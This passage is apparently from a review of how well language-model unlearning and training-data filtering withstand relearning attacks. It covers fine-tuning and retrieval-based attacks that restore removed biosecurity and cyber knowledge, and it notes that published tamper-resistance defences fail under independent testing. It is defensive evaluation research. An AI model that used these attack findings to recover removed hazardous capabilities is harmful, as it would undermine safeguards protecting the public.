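To check this, they randomly divide the forgotten facts into five groups of 157, fine-tune the unlearned model on four groups and test it on the fifth. The facts are independent, so learning the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another. If accuracy on the fifth group rises well above what a model without the facts could reach, the unlearned model must still have held them.

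They give the unlearned model and the original the same fine-tuning, then report the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group as a share of the original's. For facts learned in the long first phase of training, this recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods they tried. The rate is not corrected for guessing, but correcting it would rarely change the conclusion. If the original model scored 90% and a model without the facts scored 30%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 79% and a normalised recovery of 0.82.

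The result was different for random birthdays, which had been added by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. The original model can't score more than 100%, so the models unlearned with those two methods must have scored below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so there was little or nothing left to recover with this test. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, which is another reason to doubt that its results carry over to real people.

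Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test has limits. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming.

A model may also seem to resist retraining because it is too damaged to learn. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack restored 27 points of accuracy to a model unlearned with RMU and 30 points to one unlearned with a variant of it, but models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little.

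### Filtering the training data

Removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult, so developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. A list of keywords flagged documents, and in one version a small classifier checked some of them. The keyword filter alone discarded 8% to 9% of documents.

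The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. For an existing model, however, the developer also has to train it again.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating the biosecurity benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000.

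Filtered models can still use the target when a prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper before each question, their filtered models answered well. A retain-only model could read the abstract too, so this result does not mean that the removal failed. It still matters for dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can connect a model to a search engine. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

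Filtering also seems to do little against tendencies such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of the documents contain them, whereas a model can be rude without any special knowledge.

### Finer filters and suppression during training

A filter that discards whole documents loses harmless text and leaves stray harmful sentences in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as RMU.

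Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed a method that tolerates some classifier mistakes. They reserve part of the network for the target material and let text labelled as target material change only that part. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Text that the classifier missed tends to change the reserved part too, so zeroing those weights also removes most of its influence. The method needs 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, and they tested it only on models with up to 254 million weights.

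*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the documents that a filter removes, taking one step of gradient ascent on removed medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent badly damages a model when developers apply it after training, but here the model lost little general ability. Its related knowledge of biology suffered somewhat more than with filtering alone.

The next table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted the target text as well as an unfiltered model.

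| Study | Target text | RMU | Document filtering | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology in Wikipedia | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights | Medical papers | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Filtering looks strong in the first row and very weak in the second. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that made the attack on each model fastest. Their unfiltered model had also learned from web pages, so the filtered model may need only a little training on medical papers to match it on that kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues used yet another measure, accuracy on questions. Readers can use the figures to rank methods within a study, but not to estimate how many tokens filtering will withstand in general.

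The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method also shrank under longer attacks. By the end, their two largest models answered medical questions at least as well as models trained with token filtering.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, a student that started from random weights and copied the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. A new student learns its teacher's behaviour but not the knowledge that the teacher no longer shows. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned a target by ordinary methods, then distilled the unlearned model into a new network. This made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as after filtering.

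Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the unlearned weights *θ* with

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise and *β* sets its scale. With *α* at 0 the weights stay as they are, and with *α* at 1 only noise is left. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities. More damage makes the target harder to relearn and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

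Those results come from small models and artificial targets. UNDO still slowed relearning in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, tested on the usual biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as its original training used.

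### Training a model to resist tampering

Other developers keep the existing model and try to make it hard to fine-tune. Their claims have often failed under independent testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best last only several hundred in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues also tested 21 models, including five with published defences, one of them a version of TAR, and none withstood testing. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to the representations of harmful text. After trying many learning rates, they got the same accuracy from the protected model as from the original.

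*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests a newer method with Deeb and Roger's stricter design, comparing models that had forgotten equally well before the attack. With the new method, less of the held-out knowledge came back on both datasets, though some still did. The damage to ordinary text prediction was similar across the models.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo a removal. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget everything outside its intended field. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%, and the paper recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

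### Choosing between input tests and weight tests

Input tests, including adaptive searches, are the right evidence when a developer offers a model only through an interface and claims only that users cannot get the model to produce the target. Testers should also attack the weights if the developer releases them, lets customers fine-tune the model, or cannot rule out theft. A claim that the target is gone from the weights needs both kinds of test, however the model is deployed.

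For a weight test, the tester should fine-tune the unlearned and retain-only models on the same data, try several learning rates, and score both models on facts that the data does not contain. The tester should also report the number of examples, steps and tokens, because "resists fine-tuning" could mean resisting 16 steps or 10,000.

A short weight-tampering test is also worth running on a model that users will only access through an interface. In Che and colleagues' experiments, tampering took less computation than the leading input attacks and usually recovered more of what was removed. If the model fails the test, the developer has a reason to keep searching for a prompt that works, although the failure doesn't prove that one exists.
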